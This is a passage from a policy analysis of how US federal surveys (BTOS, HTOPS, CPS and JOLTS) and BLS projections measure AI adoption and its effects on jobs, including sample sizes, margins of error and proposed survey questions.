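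### What AI does inside a business

The supplements contain more evidence of change in tasks than in jobs. In the second supplement, 44% of AI users said AI supplemented or enhanced work that an employee already did, 11% said it performed a new task, and 10% said it performed a task that an employee used to do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of users rely on AI only to support employees' work. The figures are consistent if the 66% excludes businesses that reported no effect on tasks, which would be about half of all users.

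Businesses that hand employees' tasks to AI now tend to hand over more of them. Between the supplements, the share of these businesses that had handed over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1%, and the share that had handed over "a moderate number" rose from 13% to 22%. These businesses are still few, about 2% of all businesses if a tenth of AI users have replaced any tasks and 18% of businesses use AI.

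Tabarrok reports that 64% of businesses using AI made no changes in order to use it, while 15% trained existing staff and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills. More than half used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

Bonney and colleagues found that job cuts were more common at businesses that used AI in more functions and had invested more in changing how they operate. After they accounted for both, employees' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job cuts. This is a correlation, and a company that is already restructuring may adopt AI and cut staff at the same time. But if the link is causal, the number of people using chatbots at work is a poor early warning of layoffs, and the spread of AI through business functions is a better one.

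In September 2026 the Census Bureau invited comments on further changes to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) that would cover AI's economic effects, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).

The senators also mentioned the Annual Business Survey, a larger but slower source. *AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, found that fewer than 6% of the 850,000 firms covered by the 2018 survey used any of five AI-related technologies. Weighted by employment, the share was just over 18%. The five technologies included automated guided vehicles and machine vision, so the figures describe a different kind of AI from the chatbots that prompted the senators' letter. When Bonney and her colleagues looked for comprehensive data in early 2024, the latest studies based on the annual survey covered 2016 to 2018. BTOS produces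 a figure within weeks but lacks much of the annual survey's detail.

### What workers say

The Census Bureau also asks people about their use of AI in the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (HTOPS), which it conducts every other month. In April 2026 it published data from a sample of about 30,000 households on whether people used AI, what they thought of it and whether they had opted out of AI systems. The bureau had collected the data in June 2025, according to its *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). They were ten months old when published, a long delay given how quickly AI use was growing.

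The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, published in August 2026, gives more recent results from a survey conducted that March. It reports that 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. The most common were searching for information or technical help (37%), writing (32%) and generating ideas (32%).

Of those who had used AI for any of the tasks, 24% had used it every day in the previous week, 46% on at least one day but not every day, and 30% not at all. About 38% of all workers had used AI in the past week, and about 13% had used it daily. Among people who had ever used it at work, 30% of men and 17% of women used it daily.

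The bureau then asked those who had used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it. A quarter said less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, 15% said three to four hours and 15% said more than four. Another 10% said AI saved them no time, and 3% said it slowed them down. Among all workers, including those who had not used AI, just under a quarter saved an hour or more that week.

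These are workers' own estimates of how long the work would have taken, which few people can know precisely. The time-use questions planned for 2027 may offer a better check. The Danish study showed that saved time does not necessarily mean shorter hours or lower pay. HTOPS covers AI use on the job, so it provides little information about people whose jobs have disappeared.

Outside the agencies, a group of economists runs the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey that has included questions about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. In November 2025, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, well below the 55% in HTOPS. But 35% had used it in the previous week and 12% had used it daily, close to the 38% and 13% in HTOPS four months later. The results are largely similar when both surveys measure use over the same period, although HTOPS also covers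 other kinds of AI.

### Why the surveys disagree

Allen's April 2026 Federal Reserve note compares three surveys whose results range from 18% to 78%. The table adds the HTOPS figure and an employment-weighted version of the BTOS figure.

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure measures | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Businesses | Share of businesses that use AI | December 2025 | 18% |
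| BTOS, weighted | Businesses | Share of workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Share of workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
| HTOPS | Workers | Share of workers who have used AI for a listed task | March 2026 | 55% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Share of workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |

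One reason the figures differ is that some measure the share of businesses that use AI and others measure the share of workers. For example, in a group of 100 firms, 90 might have five workers each and ten might have 500 each. If nine of the small firms and eight of the large ones adopt AI, 17% of firms use it. But those 17 firms employ 4,045 of the 5,450 workers, so 74% of workers have an employer that uses AI. If half of the people at those firms use it themselves, a survey of workers would find 37%, and all three figures would be correct.

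The real American economy is similarly lopsided. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but provide only 27% of jobs. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms but provide 56% of jobs, and they are more likely to adopt AI. BTOS results mainly reflect small firms because the bureau does not give large businesses a higher chance of selection. Allen considers such differences in samples and units the main reason the surveys' results differ.

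However, the bureau's figures suggest that firm size explains only part of the gap. Weighting by employment raises the BTOS result from 18% to 32%, still far below the 78% from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conducts among executives. Before weighting, 69% of firms in the Atlanta survey used AI. That survey includes many more large firms than BTOS does, but only 37% of BTOS firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in the spring of 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Even a sample made up entirely of such firms would not have produced 69% with the BTOS question.

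Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven kinds of technology, including text generation, robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, which can remind people of uses that a single yes-or-no question would not. BTOS also asks only about the past two weeks, and about one in ten respondents in late 2025 did not know whether their business had used AI. Allen adds that executives may now feel pressure to report using AI, which would raise the Atlanta figure.

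Allen recommends BTOS for the share of businesses that use AI and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who do. He treats the Atlanta figure as an upper bound on access to AI at work. The weighted BTOS figure may be more useful to the senators than the headline rate, because they asked about workers.

More than half of businesses in payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) explains that the exact figure, 55.9%, refers to businesses in Ramp's own transaction data. It leaves out free tools and purchases made outside Ramp, and it includes subscriptions that nobody uses. It should not replace the 25% from BTOS as an estimate for American businesses in general.

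### How BLS builds AI into its projections

While the Census Bureau measures current use, BLS publishes annual projections of employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations in about 300 industries. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains how these projections account for AI. Staff start with the historical trend, assuming that productivity and technology will advance much as they did in the past. They then use estimates of exposure to AI to choose occupations for closer research, and consult studies and experts. They change an occupation's projection only where they find "convincing evidence", and even then cautiously.

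The occupational case studies that the senators praised describe this approach for particular jobs, using information available in June 2024. In the latest projections, for 2025 to 2035, most AI-related adjustments are in computing, the arts and media, business administration and legal services. Some raise projected employment and others lower it. According to TechInformed, BLS expects customer service employment to fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, partly because computers will handle more conversations, and data science employment to grow by 35%, partly because of demand for AI systems.

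BLS has good reason to be cautious, because employers often take years to work out how to use a new technology. Caution keeps it from following predictions that turn out to be wrong, but it also means the projections will be slow to reflect a break with the past, which BLS acknowledges is possible with AI. The projections also do not isolate AI's share of a decline. For example, BLS expects employment of data entry keyers to fall by 26%, but it attributes the decline to a mix of AI, optical character recognition and mobile data capture.

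### The exposure categories

On 27 August 2026, BLS published a table that classifies 831 occupations' exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that the table combines five outside sources. Three are theoretical ratings of how well AI could do or assist with an occupation's work. The other two are Anthropic's "observed exposure" measure, which draws on records of what people do with Claude, and a source that draws on records of what people do with Microsoft's Copilot.

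The five sources use different scales, so BLS first converts each score into a rank. Suppose the three theoretical sources rank bookkeepers above 90%, 80% and 60% of occupations, and the two usage sources rank them above 70% and 50%. BLS takes the median of each set, which gives 80% for theory and 60% for usage. A clustering algorithm then groups occupations with similar pairs of numbers into the four categories. Where a source does not cover an occupation, BLS estimates the missing rank from the other sources and the occupation's broad group, as it did for 211 of the 4,155 ranks.

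The "very high" category contains 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total. BLS projects that employment will grow by almost 4% for web developers and fall by 5% for customer service representatives, although both occupations are in this category.

BLS warns against reading the categories as forecasts of employment, wages, productivity, adoption or the replacement of workers. The categories do not distinguish between AI that does a job and AI that helps someone do it. They are also relative, so the table cannot show whether exposure is growing. If AI became more capable in every occupation by the same amount, the ranking would not change. The theoretical sources are based on AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier.

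Three of the five sources are not independent of one another. Two are sets of theoretical ratings that use the same framework, which Eloundou and colleagues developed for theirs. The third, Anthropic's measure, counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one that AI could speed up. Errors in the Eloundou ratings could therefore affect two of the sources, and a flaw in the framework could affect all three.

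Evidence from workers casts further doubt on both kinds of source. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used the Real-Time Population Survey to ask people which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they regularly did, and which of those they did with generative AI. Theoretical exposure scores, including two that BLS uses, explained 5% to 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations. Clerical occupations tended to have high exposure but comparatively low adoption, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills.

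A different weakness of chat records is that they usually do not show the user's occupation. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to polish a contract and a nurse who asks it to polish a report may both appear to be editing documents. In one dataset, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under the task "Edit written materials or documents", which belongs to occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. Bick and colleagues conclude that estimates of AI use by occupation based on such records are probably inaccurate. That objection applies to the two usage sources in the BLS table and to the payroll study's finding that young workers fared worst in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude.

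Bick and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for a worker's occupation first. But their survey typically gets only 5,000 to 6,000 responses to its AI questions, spread over hundreds of occupations, so a single quarter's data reveal little about any one occupation.

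## Can the monthly household survey measure AI's effects?

The Current Population Survey (CPS) covers more than 40,000 employed people every month, several times the quarterly sample of the Real-Time Population Survey. It records their occupations, hours and earnings, but its interviewers do not ask about AI use. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Todd Young, the senators suggested adding AI supplements and questions about tasks. A few such questions would put a worker's use of AI and what happened to her job in the same federal record, which no American source does now. The answers would be reliable for the whole country and for broad groups of workers, but the sample is too small to give reliable results for a single occupation or for young people within one.

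### How the survey reaches people

The Census Bureau samples addresses, not named people. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook, the Census Bureau divides the country into 1,987 areas, each a county or a group of neighboring counties, and selects 852 of them. Within those areas it picks small clusters of homes to reduce interviewers' travel. The share of households it selects ranges from about 1 in 200 in some states to 1 in 3,000 in others, because the survey has to produce usable figures for small states as well as large ones. These numbers describe the design based on the 2010 census. The Bureau of Labor Statistics scheduled the switch to a new set of addresses for April 2025 to July 2026.

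A household answers for four months in a row, leaves the survey for eight months and returns for four more. A bookkeeper's household that joined in January 2027 would answer from January to April in both 2027 and 2028. In any month, three-quarters of the sample was also in the survey the month before, and half was in it a year earlier.

An interviewer normally visits in the first month and phones in most of the others. One responsible person answers for every household member aged 15 or over. The questions cover one week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month.

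Having one person answer for the whole household saves time, but it works poorly for questions about AI. A mother may know that her son works 30 hours a week at an insurance office but not that he drafts his emails with a chatbot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) lists this problem among the survey's sources of error. The survey would probably miss some AI use as a result, especially by young adults who live with their parents.

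### How an agency adds a supplement

Interviewers ask supplement questions after the standard ones on work and job search, so the supplement cannot influence that month's answers about employment. Most months already have a supplement, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) handbook. BLS runs some itself, including one on contingent work (jobs that people do not expect to last), which it proposed to revise in February (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Other agencies also sponsor supplements. In *Agency Information Collection Activities Comment Request Application Package for Current Population* (2026), AmeriCorps seeks to renew one on volunteering and civic life, a subject it has worked on with the Census Bureau since 2002.

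A supplement on internet use, sponsored by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives an idea of the cost. NTIA's *2025 Internet Use Survey Information Collection* (2025) proposed 61 questions for the November 2025 CPS, after 17 earlier surveys since 1994. According to NTIA's *Supporting Statement*, the questions would take ten minutes in each of about 50,000 households. The Census Bureau charged $1.07 million to test the questions, ask them, and produce tables and a public data file. The cost per household is low, about $21, because the interviewer is already talking to the family.

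For questions about a person's own online activities, the draft questionnaire from NTIA (2025) has the computer randomly pick one internet user aged 15 or over in the household. The interviewer asks "Do you" or "Does NAME", so another household member can answer for that person. Asking about only one person shortens the interview, but it would cut the sample for an AI question roughly in half, because the average CPS household has about two people aged 16 or over.

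The draft had no question on generative AI, although NTIA wrote it for a survey three years after ChatGPT's release. The closest question was whether the person communicated with a digital assistant, "such as Alexa, Siri, or Google Assistant". NTIA aims to repeat the survey every other November, if it has the money. The next would be in November 2027, and adding a question on generative AI to it would be easier than starting a new supplement.

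### The questions on offer

Economists had asked for an AI supplement in September 2025, before the senators did. Their letter, *Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called for the supplement to include questions about entry-level work and training. Neither letter proposed wording for the questions.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* in June 2026. The paper proposes three questions for every monthly interview and a longer supplement once a year. Interviewers would first read out a definition of generative AI, with examples such as ChatGPT and Claude.

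The first monthly question begins, "In the past month, did you use generative AI tools", and is limited to work-related tasks. People who answer yes would then report how often they use the tools, from daily to once or less, and whether their employer provides them or pays for subscriptions. At the pace NTIA assumed for its supplement, three questions would take about half a minute per worker, plus the time to read the definition. The basic interview averages 8.1 minutes, according to PRIA's *Bureau Seeks to Keep Polling 60K Homes Monthly* (2026), a summary of a BLS notice.

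The annual supplement's 21 questions cover the kinds of AI people use, how long they use it, what they use it for, and what training and rules their employers provide. People who do not use AI at work would give their main reason, such as privacy concerns or an employer's ban. Some questions resemble ones the Census Bureau already asks in other surveys. Workers would estimate how many more hours they would need without AI, as they do in HTOPS, the bureau's household pulse survey. They would also say whether AI had taken over a small, moderate or large number of tasks, the same choices businesses have in BTOS. Economists could then compare what workers and businesses report.

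The draft only partly covers the senators' request for questions about tasks. Interviewers would ask which types of work people did with AI, from a list that includes writing, coding and data analysis. The answers would not show whether bookkeepers now spend less time entering invoices and more time chasing unpaid bills. To find out, interviewers would have to ask workers about all their main tasks, whether or not they used AI for them, as Bick and colleagues did in their online survey.

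### What the answers could reveal

The monthly questions would be most useful when combined with the repeated interviews. Suppose the bookkeeper says in January that she uses AI every day. If she is unemployed in March, or her hours have fallen from 40 to 25, an economist can link that change to her earlier answer and check whether bookkeepers who did not use AI in January fared better or worse.

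The national sample is large enough to compare how often workers who use AI and workers who don't are out of work a month later. Suppose that half of the employed people in the sample use AI, that three-quarters of both users and non-users remain in the survey the next month, and that about 2% of each group are then out of work. The margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 0.3 percentage points, before allowing for the survey's complex design. A gap between 2% and 2.5% would therefore be detectable within a month or two.

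Such a gap would not prove that AI was responsible. As in Denmark, workers who use AI probably differed from non-users before they started using it. Repeated interviews help a little, because an economist can compare the same person's hours before and after she starts using AI. But whatever led her to start, such as a new manager or a reorganization, may also have changed her hours. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that, even with its questions, the CPS could not establish AI's causal effects on employment.

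The questions would also miss some of the people most affected. The monthly version would ask only workers who use AI whether their employer provides it. A bookkeeper who loses her job to invoice software she never touched would appear in the data as a non-user with no AI at work. The annual supplement is better because it asks everyone with a job whether their employer provides AI. Neither version would reveal much about a graduate who cannot find a first job, since she has no work to use AI for. Because the Census Bureau follows addresses, someone who loses her job and moves back in with her parents leaves the sample.

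One supplement question comes close to covering displacement. Workers who use AI would say whether it had changed "the number of people in your immediate work team" over the last six months. The answers would show how many AI users believe their teams have shrunk or grown because of it, but they could not provide a count of jobs. If a team of six loses one person, each of the five who remain could report the same loss, and they may not know why she left. The worker who left would get the question only if she had found another job in which she used AI, and she would then answer it about her new team.

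The wording would need to change over time. The Foundation for American Innovation considers consistent definitions arguably the most important reason to collect federal data, but it expects its own definition to go out of date as new products appear. New wording can shift the results, as the jump in the BTOS figures after the new question of November 2025 showed. Each of the CPS's eight rotation groups, the sets of households that enter the survey together, is itself a national sample, so BLS could give four groups the old wording and four the new for a few months and measure the difference.

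### How precise would the answers be?

According to *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), the CPS has 60,000 eligible households, the same number as in 1981, while the population it covers has grown by 61% since then. The response rate, in percent, has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s over the last 15 years. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago.

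Fifty responses represent about 175,000 people, or roughly a thousandth of the labor force, so a net change of fewer than 50 responses can move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. BLS now needs two months of data to tell that a 0.18-point change in the rate is statistically significant, up from one month twenty years ago.

The falling response rate may also distort the results, but the rate is a poor guide to how much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes on its response-rate page that such rates "don't relate well to nonresponse bias", the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who do not. If heavy AI users were harder to reach than other people of the same age and education, the CPS would understate AI use however large its sample.

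If an occupation has 350,000 workers and each respondent represents 3,500 people, the survey will include about 100 of those workers. Suppose half of them say they use AI, which is close to the 55% that the Census Bureau found among all workers in March 2026. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or 5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 10 points either way, so the true share could easily be 41% or 59%. At the 90% level that BLS generally uses, the margin is still about 8 points.

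The table shows the same calculation for groups of other sizes. The figure for all workers is based on an assumed total of about 160 million employed people, and the last row is based on the assumption that a tenth of the occupation's workers are young.

| Group | Workers | Approximate respondents | 95% margin around a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employed people | 160 million | 46,000 | ±0.5 points |
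| A broad group of occupations | 16 million | 4,600 | ±1.4 points |
| A very large occupation | 3.5 million | 1,000 | ±3 points |
| The occupation in the example | 350,000 | 100 | ±10 points |
| Young workers in that occupation | 35,000 | 10 | ±31 points |

The real margins of error would usually be wider. The formula assumes that the Census Bureau drew each respondent separately, but the Bureau selects homes in clusters and collects answers about everyone in a home. Neighbors and relatives tend to resemble one another, so a second person from the same street or family adds less information than a stranger would.

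The survey can produce precise estimates for broad groups. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*, the unemployment rate for people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree is 2.8%, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.59% to 3.01%. If the survey included questions about AI, it could similarly show whether AI use was rising nationally, whether graduates used it more than other workers, and whether office workers who used it were losing hours.

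The survey could not reliably track a typical occupation from month to month. If AI use in the example occupation rose from 50% to 60% between two samples with no households in common, the margin of error on the change would be about 14 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Consecutive months share most of their households, which narrows the margin, but AI use is unlikely to rise by ten points in a single month. The survey would be almost useless for young workers in the occupation, because among ten respondents, the 19% shortfall in the payroll study would be a difference of about two people.

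BLS's publication rules would not prevent misleading figures. According to its 2018 guide, the agency generally publishes monthly percentages for groups of more than 75,000 people. At today's sample size, a group of 75,000 would include just over 21 respondents, and the margin of error for a share of 50% would be about 21 percentage points.

Combining months makes the estimate more precise, but the gain is limited because many of the records describe the same people. Twelve months of interviews would produce about 1,200 records for the example occupation, but under the rotation pattern, a full year's sample contains only about 3.4 times as many different households as one month's. That would give about 340 different workers and a margin of error of around 5 points, or slightly less because repeat answers add some information. A yearly figure of that quality would be useful for comparing occupations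 but slow to reveal a sudden change. The annual supplement could not match that precision, because it would reach only the 100 or so workers in the sample that month.

Economists who need figures for detailed occupations will have to use much larger sources, such as the wage records that employers file with the states. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends them for this purpose and presents its CPS questions as a complement.

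### The plan to let people answer online

BLS and the Census Bureau have a more urgent problem than AI: the survey is deteriorating. Data collection is its largest expense, and the cost is rising while fewer people agree to take part. In its April 2026 report, BLS delivered the modernization plan that the Senate Appropriations Committee had requested. The main proposal is to let households answer online, which some have requested and the survey does not yet allow.

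People may answer the same question differently on a screen than they would to a trained interviewer, which survey specialists call a mode effect. For example, an interviewer might get people to mention a job application, while people at a screen skip past the question. Some of them would then be counted as "not in the labor force" instead of "unemployed", and the unemployment rate would fall even though nothing had changed in the economy.

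The agencies have tested the online questionnaire, but not on the scale needed to measure mode effects. A 2025 field test covered 8,000 new respondents and 8,000 who had recently finished their eight months in the CPS. It mainly checked software and logistics, and it also tested payments to encourage responses. The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026) lists a second test planned for July to October 2026, which BLS also describes as limited.

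BLS therefore wants to run a second survey alongside the official one for about 18 months. The second survey would contact 45,000 households a month, about 40,000 of which BLS expects to be eligible, and would have its own interviewers so that the official survey did not lose staff. With two months of data, BLS could detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points between the two unemployment rates, equal to more than 400,000 people. A smaller difference caused by how people take the survey could go unnoticed for longer. Still, the test would be much larger than the one before the last major redesign, in 1994, which covered 12,000 households.

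The agencies estimate the plan's cost at about $60 million a year, which is about 8% of BLS's 2026 appropriation and more than 50 times the price of NTIA's supplement. BLS warns that without the parallel survey, the unemployment rate could shift in ways the agency could not explain, or the agency might be unable to produce estimates for a month or more.

In 2025, NTIA gave 2027 as the date for online answering. Under the April plan, the parallel survey would run until the middle of 2028 even if it began in January 2027, and online answers would enter the official figures only after that. BLS would then add households from the parallel survey to the official sample. If it kept all 40,000, the margin in the example occupation would shrink from about 10 points to about 7.6, assuming the same response rate. The larger sample would meaningfully improve estimates for states and broad groups, but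 the CPS would still be poorly suited to measuring single occupations.

If BLS added questions about AI now, the switch to online answering would interrupt the series a few years later. AI use might then appear to jump simply because people who like to answer online also like to use AI. The parallel survey would be a good place to measure that effect in advance, but BLS does not propose to use it for this. Its report mentions AI in one sentence near the end, which suggests that the CPS could "lead the way" in showing how AI affects workers. The sentence is in a passage on a larger redesign "in the coming years", and BLS gives no questions, date or budget for this work.

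By early December 2026, BLS had not announced an AI supplement to the CPS. In April it had sought to extend the survey for another three years, according to Govly's *BLS Seeks Comment on Extension of Current Population Survey Information Collection* (2026), but the published summaries of that request do not mention AI. BLS plans to put its first AI questions in a different household survey, the American Time Use Survey, for two years from January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026).

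## Can employers say which hires and layoffs are due to AI?

Employers know whom they hired, whom they let go and what they paid. They often do not know how much AI influenced those decisions, and those that do may have reasons not to say. The senators asked for both the facts and AI's role in them through the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), whose sample is small for either purpose.

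### What JOLTS counts

Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks a sample of employers how many people were on the payroll, how many jobs were open on the last business day, and how many people joined and left. Employers divide the people who left into quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations, such as retirements. *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports 7.3 million openings and 5.1 million hires for July. It also reports that 5.1 million people left their jobs, 1.7 million of them through layoffs and discharges. BLS publishes these figures by industry, region, state and size of workplace, but not by occupation.

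Some of the definitions affect how well the data capture AI's effects on jobs. "Layoffs and discharges" include people fired for misconduct and seasonal workers whose jobs have ended. A job is open only if the employer is actively recruiting from outside, so a bookkeeping post that a hospital decides not to fill does not count. Agency temps and outside contractors count at the firm that employs them, not where they work, so a hospital that replaces a contractor's billing clerks with software does not report those job losses as layoffs.

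The survey samples establishments, which are single physical locations, so a company with 40 clinics has 40 establishments. Published figures for the sample's size differ because some are old and others count only the establishments that respond. An older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) handbook chapter on the survey gave a target of about 16,400, and a BLS filing from May 2018 gave about 16,500. BLS has since enlarged the sample to about 21,000, but fewer than half respond. In April 2022, the sample had 20,353 establishments and 7,338 responded, according to a later BLS filing, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*. The response rate was 37%, excluding establishments that had closed. The Foundation for American Innovation is referring to these respondents when it writes that 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month.

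Most establishments stay in the survey for 36 months. Those with 5,000 or more employees are almost certain to be in it for as long as they remain that large, according to the current Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook chapter, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*. The sample therefore covers more workers than the number of establishments suggests. In April 2021, the sampled establishments employed 16.5 million people, about one in eight of the workers the survey represents.

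### The occupation and pay of people hired or leaving

The senators' first request was for the occupations and wages of new hires and of workers who leave. The main argument for it is that the data would show changes sooner. The Congressional Research Service explains that BLS's large annual survey of employment by occupation combines three years of data, so it can show changes only over three-year periods. JOLTS, by contrast, comes out monthly, about a month after the period it covers.

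Recent figures on hiring and job openings don't show which occupations employers were hiring for. Employers in finance and insurance hired about 92,000 people in July 2026, down from 151,000 a year earlier. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that openings then jumped in finance and professional services in October, while overall hiring and layoff rates held steady. Insurers may have been looking for engineers to build AI systems or for clerks to replace those who had quit, and data by occupation would help show which.

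The Foundation for American Innovation objects that the extra questions would substantially increase the burden on businesses and could reduce response rates. The current form takes about ten minutes. Suppose a large hospital hires 60 people in a month and loses 50. If it took two minutes to look up each person's pay and match their job title to one of more than 800 occupations, the form would take almost four hours. Participation is voluntary, so the hospital could stop responding.

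JOLTS response rates are already lowest in the industries where the senators would most want answers. In April 2022, the rate was 24% in the information industry, which includes software publishers, and 31% in finance and insurance. BLS would see any further decline quickly. It began publishing response rates for every industry, region and size class with the January 2026 figures, according to *JOLTS response rates have been added to the online public database* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

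The small number of respondents also limits how finely BLS could break down the results. BLS considers a standard error too high if it exceeds 30% of the estimate. The table gives the average percentages for 2021.

| | Hires | Layoffs and discharges |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 2% | 6% |
| Professional and business services | 5% | 12% |
| Finance and insurance | 10% | 23% |
| Information | 15% | 37% |

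Layoffs in the information industry exceed the limit even without a breakdown by occupation. National figures on hiring for broad groups, such as office support or computing, would probably be usable, but monthly figures on layoffs of programmers would not be. The Foundation for American Innovation would rather get that level of detail by having states add occupations to their wage records.

### A count of AI-related hires and layoffs

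The second request in the letter published by Senator Todd Young's office was for the number of hires, job postings and layoffs "directly related to the business' use of AI". The Census Bureau's business survey records only whether AI raised or lowered a firm's employment, whereas JOLTS could provide a count to compare with total layoffs. Some managers do know when AI led to layoffs. For example, those who close a call center soon after installing a chatbot to take the calls have a fair idea of the cause. BLS also promises employers confidentiality, so they would have less reason to tailor their answers to investors or unions.

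But AI layoffs are still too rare for a survey of this size to measure reliably each month. Suppose one establishment in every 1,000 laid someone off because of AI in a given month. Of 7,500 respondents, 7 or 8 would report it. The chance variation in a count of rare events is roughly its square root, here about 2.7, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 5.4. That is about 70% of the expected number, so BLS might receive anything from 2 to 13 reports. Even if the number of reports doubled the next month, the rise could be due to chance. Adding up a full year of reports would narrow the margin to about 21%, if the reports were independent.

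The example's rate of one in 1,000 may even be too high. In the Census Bureau's survey last winter, about 360 of every 100,000 businesses said AI had reduced their employment over six months. Spread evenly over those months, that is about 60 a month, compared with 100 in the example.

An estimate of the number of workers would be even less precise, because BLS weights each answer to represent establishments it did not reach. In April 2022, 492 respondents in professional and business services represented about 1.7 million establishments, an average of about 3,400 each. If one respondent with that weight reported laying off two bookkeepers because of AI, it would add 6,800 layoffs to the national estimate.

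A larger sample would reduce these errors but would still miss jobs that employers decide not to fill. Most of the evidence on young workers points to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. An employer can report that it hired three people to run its AI systems, but JOLTS does not record the five trainees it decided not to recruit. The results could therefore show AI creating more jobs than it eliminates at a firm that has closed its main entry route for beginners.

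The survey would also tend to miss the worst-hit firms. BLS found that establishments going out of business were less likely to respond. BLS uses a model to estimate the hires and separations the survey misses, but the model is based on past patterns and could not show whether AI caused a translation agency to close.

### Why employers get the cause wrong

Some employers exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, a practice called "AI-washing". In 2025, companies cited AI when they laid off thousands of workers, and outside observers suspected that some did so to appear innovative. The Congressional Research Service lists slowing sales, earlier over-hiring and government policy as other explanations for the layoffs. Blaming AI lets a chief executive present cuts as part of a plan for the future instead of admitting the mistake of over-hiring.

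Other employers have reasons to play down AI's role. Workers may resist a new system if they expect to lose their jobs to it, and companies may worry about proposals to tax the use of AI. Overstatement and understatement do not necessarily cancel out, and the balance between them can change. If a legislature took up such a tax, employers might report fewer AI layoffs even if the actual number had not changed.

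Even an honest employer sees only part of AI's effect on jobs. Suppose a hospital pays an outside company to handle its bills, then buys AI software to do the work and cancels the contract. The billing company lays off 20 clerks. It may not use AI at all, and would correctly report that none of the layoffs were related to its own use of AI. The hospital laid nobody off, so it would also report zero, even though the clerks lost their jobs because of AI. The same happens when a firm lays off workers after losing customers to a competitor that uses AI to charge less.

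BLS has faced this problem before. In the early 2000s it asked employers what caused each mass layoff, meaning one that led to at least 50 claims for unemployment insurance. From 2004 through 2011, employers reported laying off an average of 11,000 workers a year because work was moving out of the United States. Economists later compared changes in employment across industries with the growth of imports, and linked imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 American manufacturing jobs a year over the same period.

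The second figure is almost seven times the first, but employers did not necessarily conceal six layoffs in seven. The figures count different things:

| | Employers' reports | Trade studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Work moved to any foreign country | Competition from Chinese imports |
| What they count | Workers laid off | Fall in the number of jobs |
| Small layoffs and unfilled posts | Left out | Included |
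| Industries | Not only manufacturing | Manufacturing |

A furniture maker that lost its customers to Chinese imports, but had not moved any work abroad, could truthfully tell BLS that demand had fallen, even though trade was the cause. The senators' wording would miss similar cases because it covers only "the business' use of AI" and leaves out AI used by anyone else. The precedent is good evidence that such a question will miss much of AI's effect on jobs, but the seven-to-one ratio should not be applied to AI.

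### What employers have disclosed so far

In March 2025, New York began asking employers whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to their large layoffs. The question is a checkbox on the notice that companies must file with the state before such layoffs under its Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Employers that tick the box must name the technology. SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* explains that the law applies to companies with 50 or more employees, and to layoffs of at least 25 workers or a third of a site's workforce.

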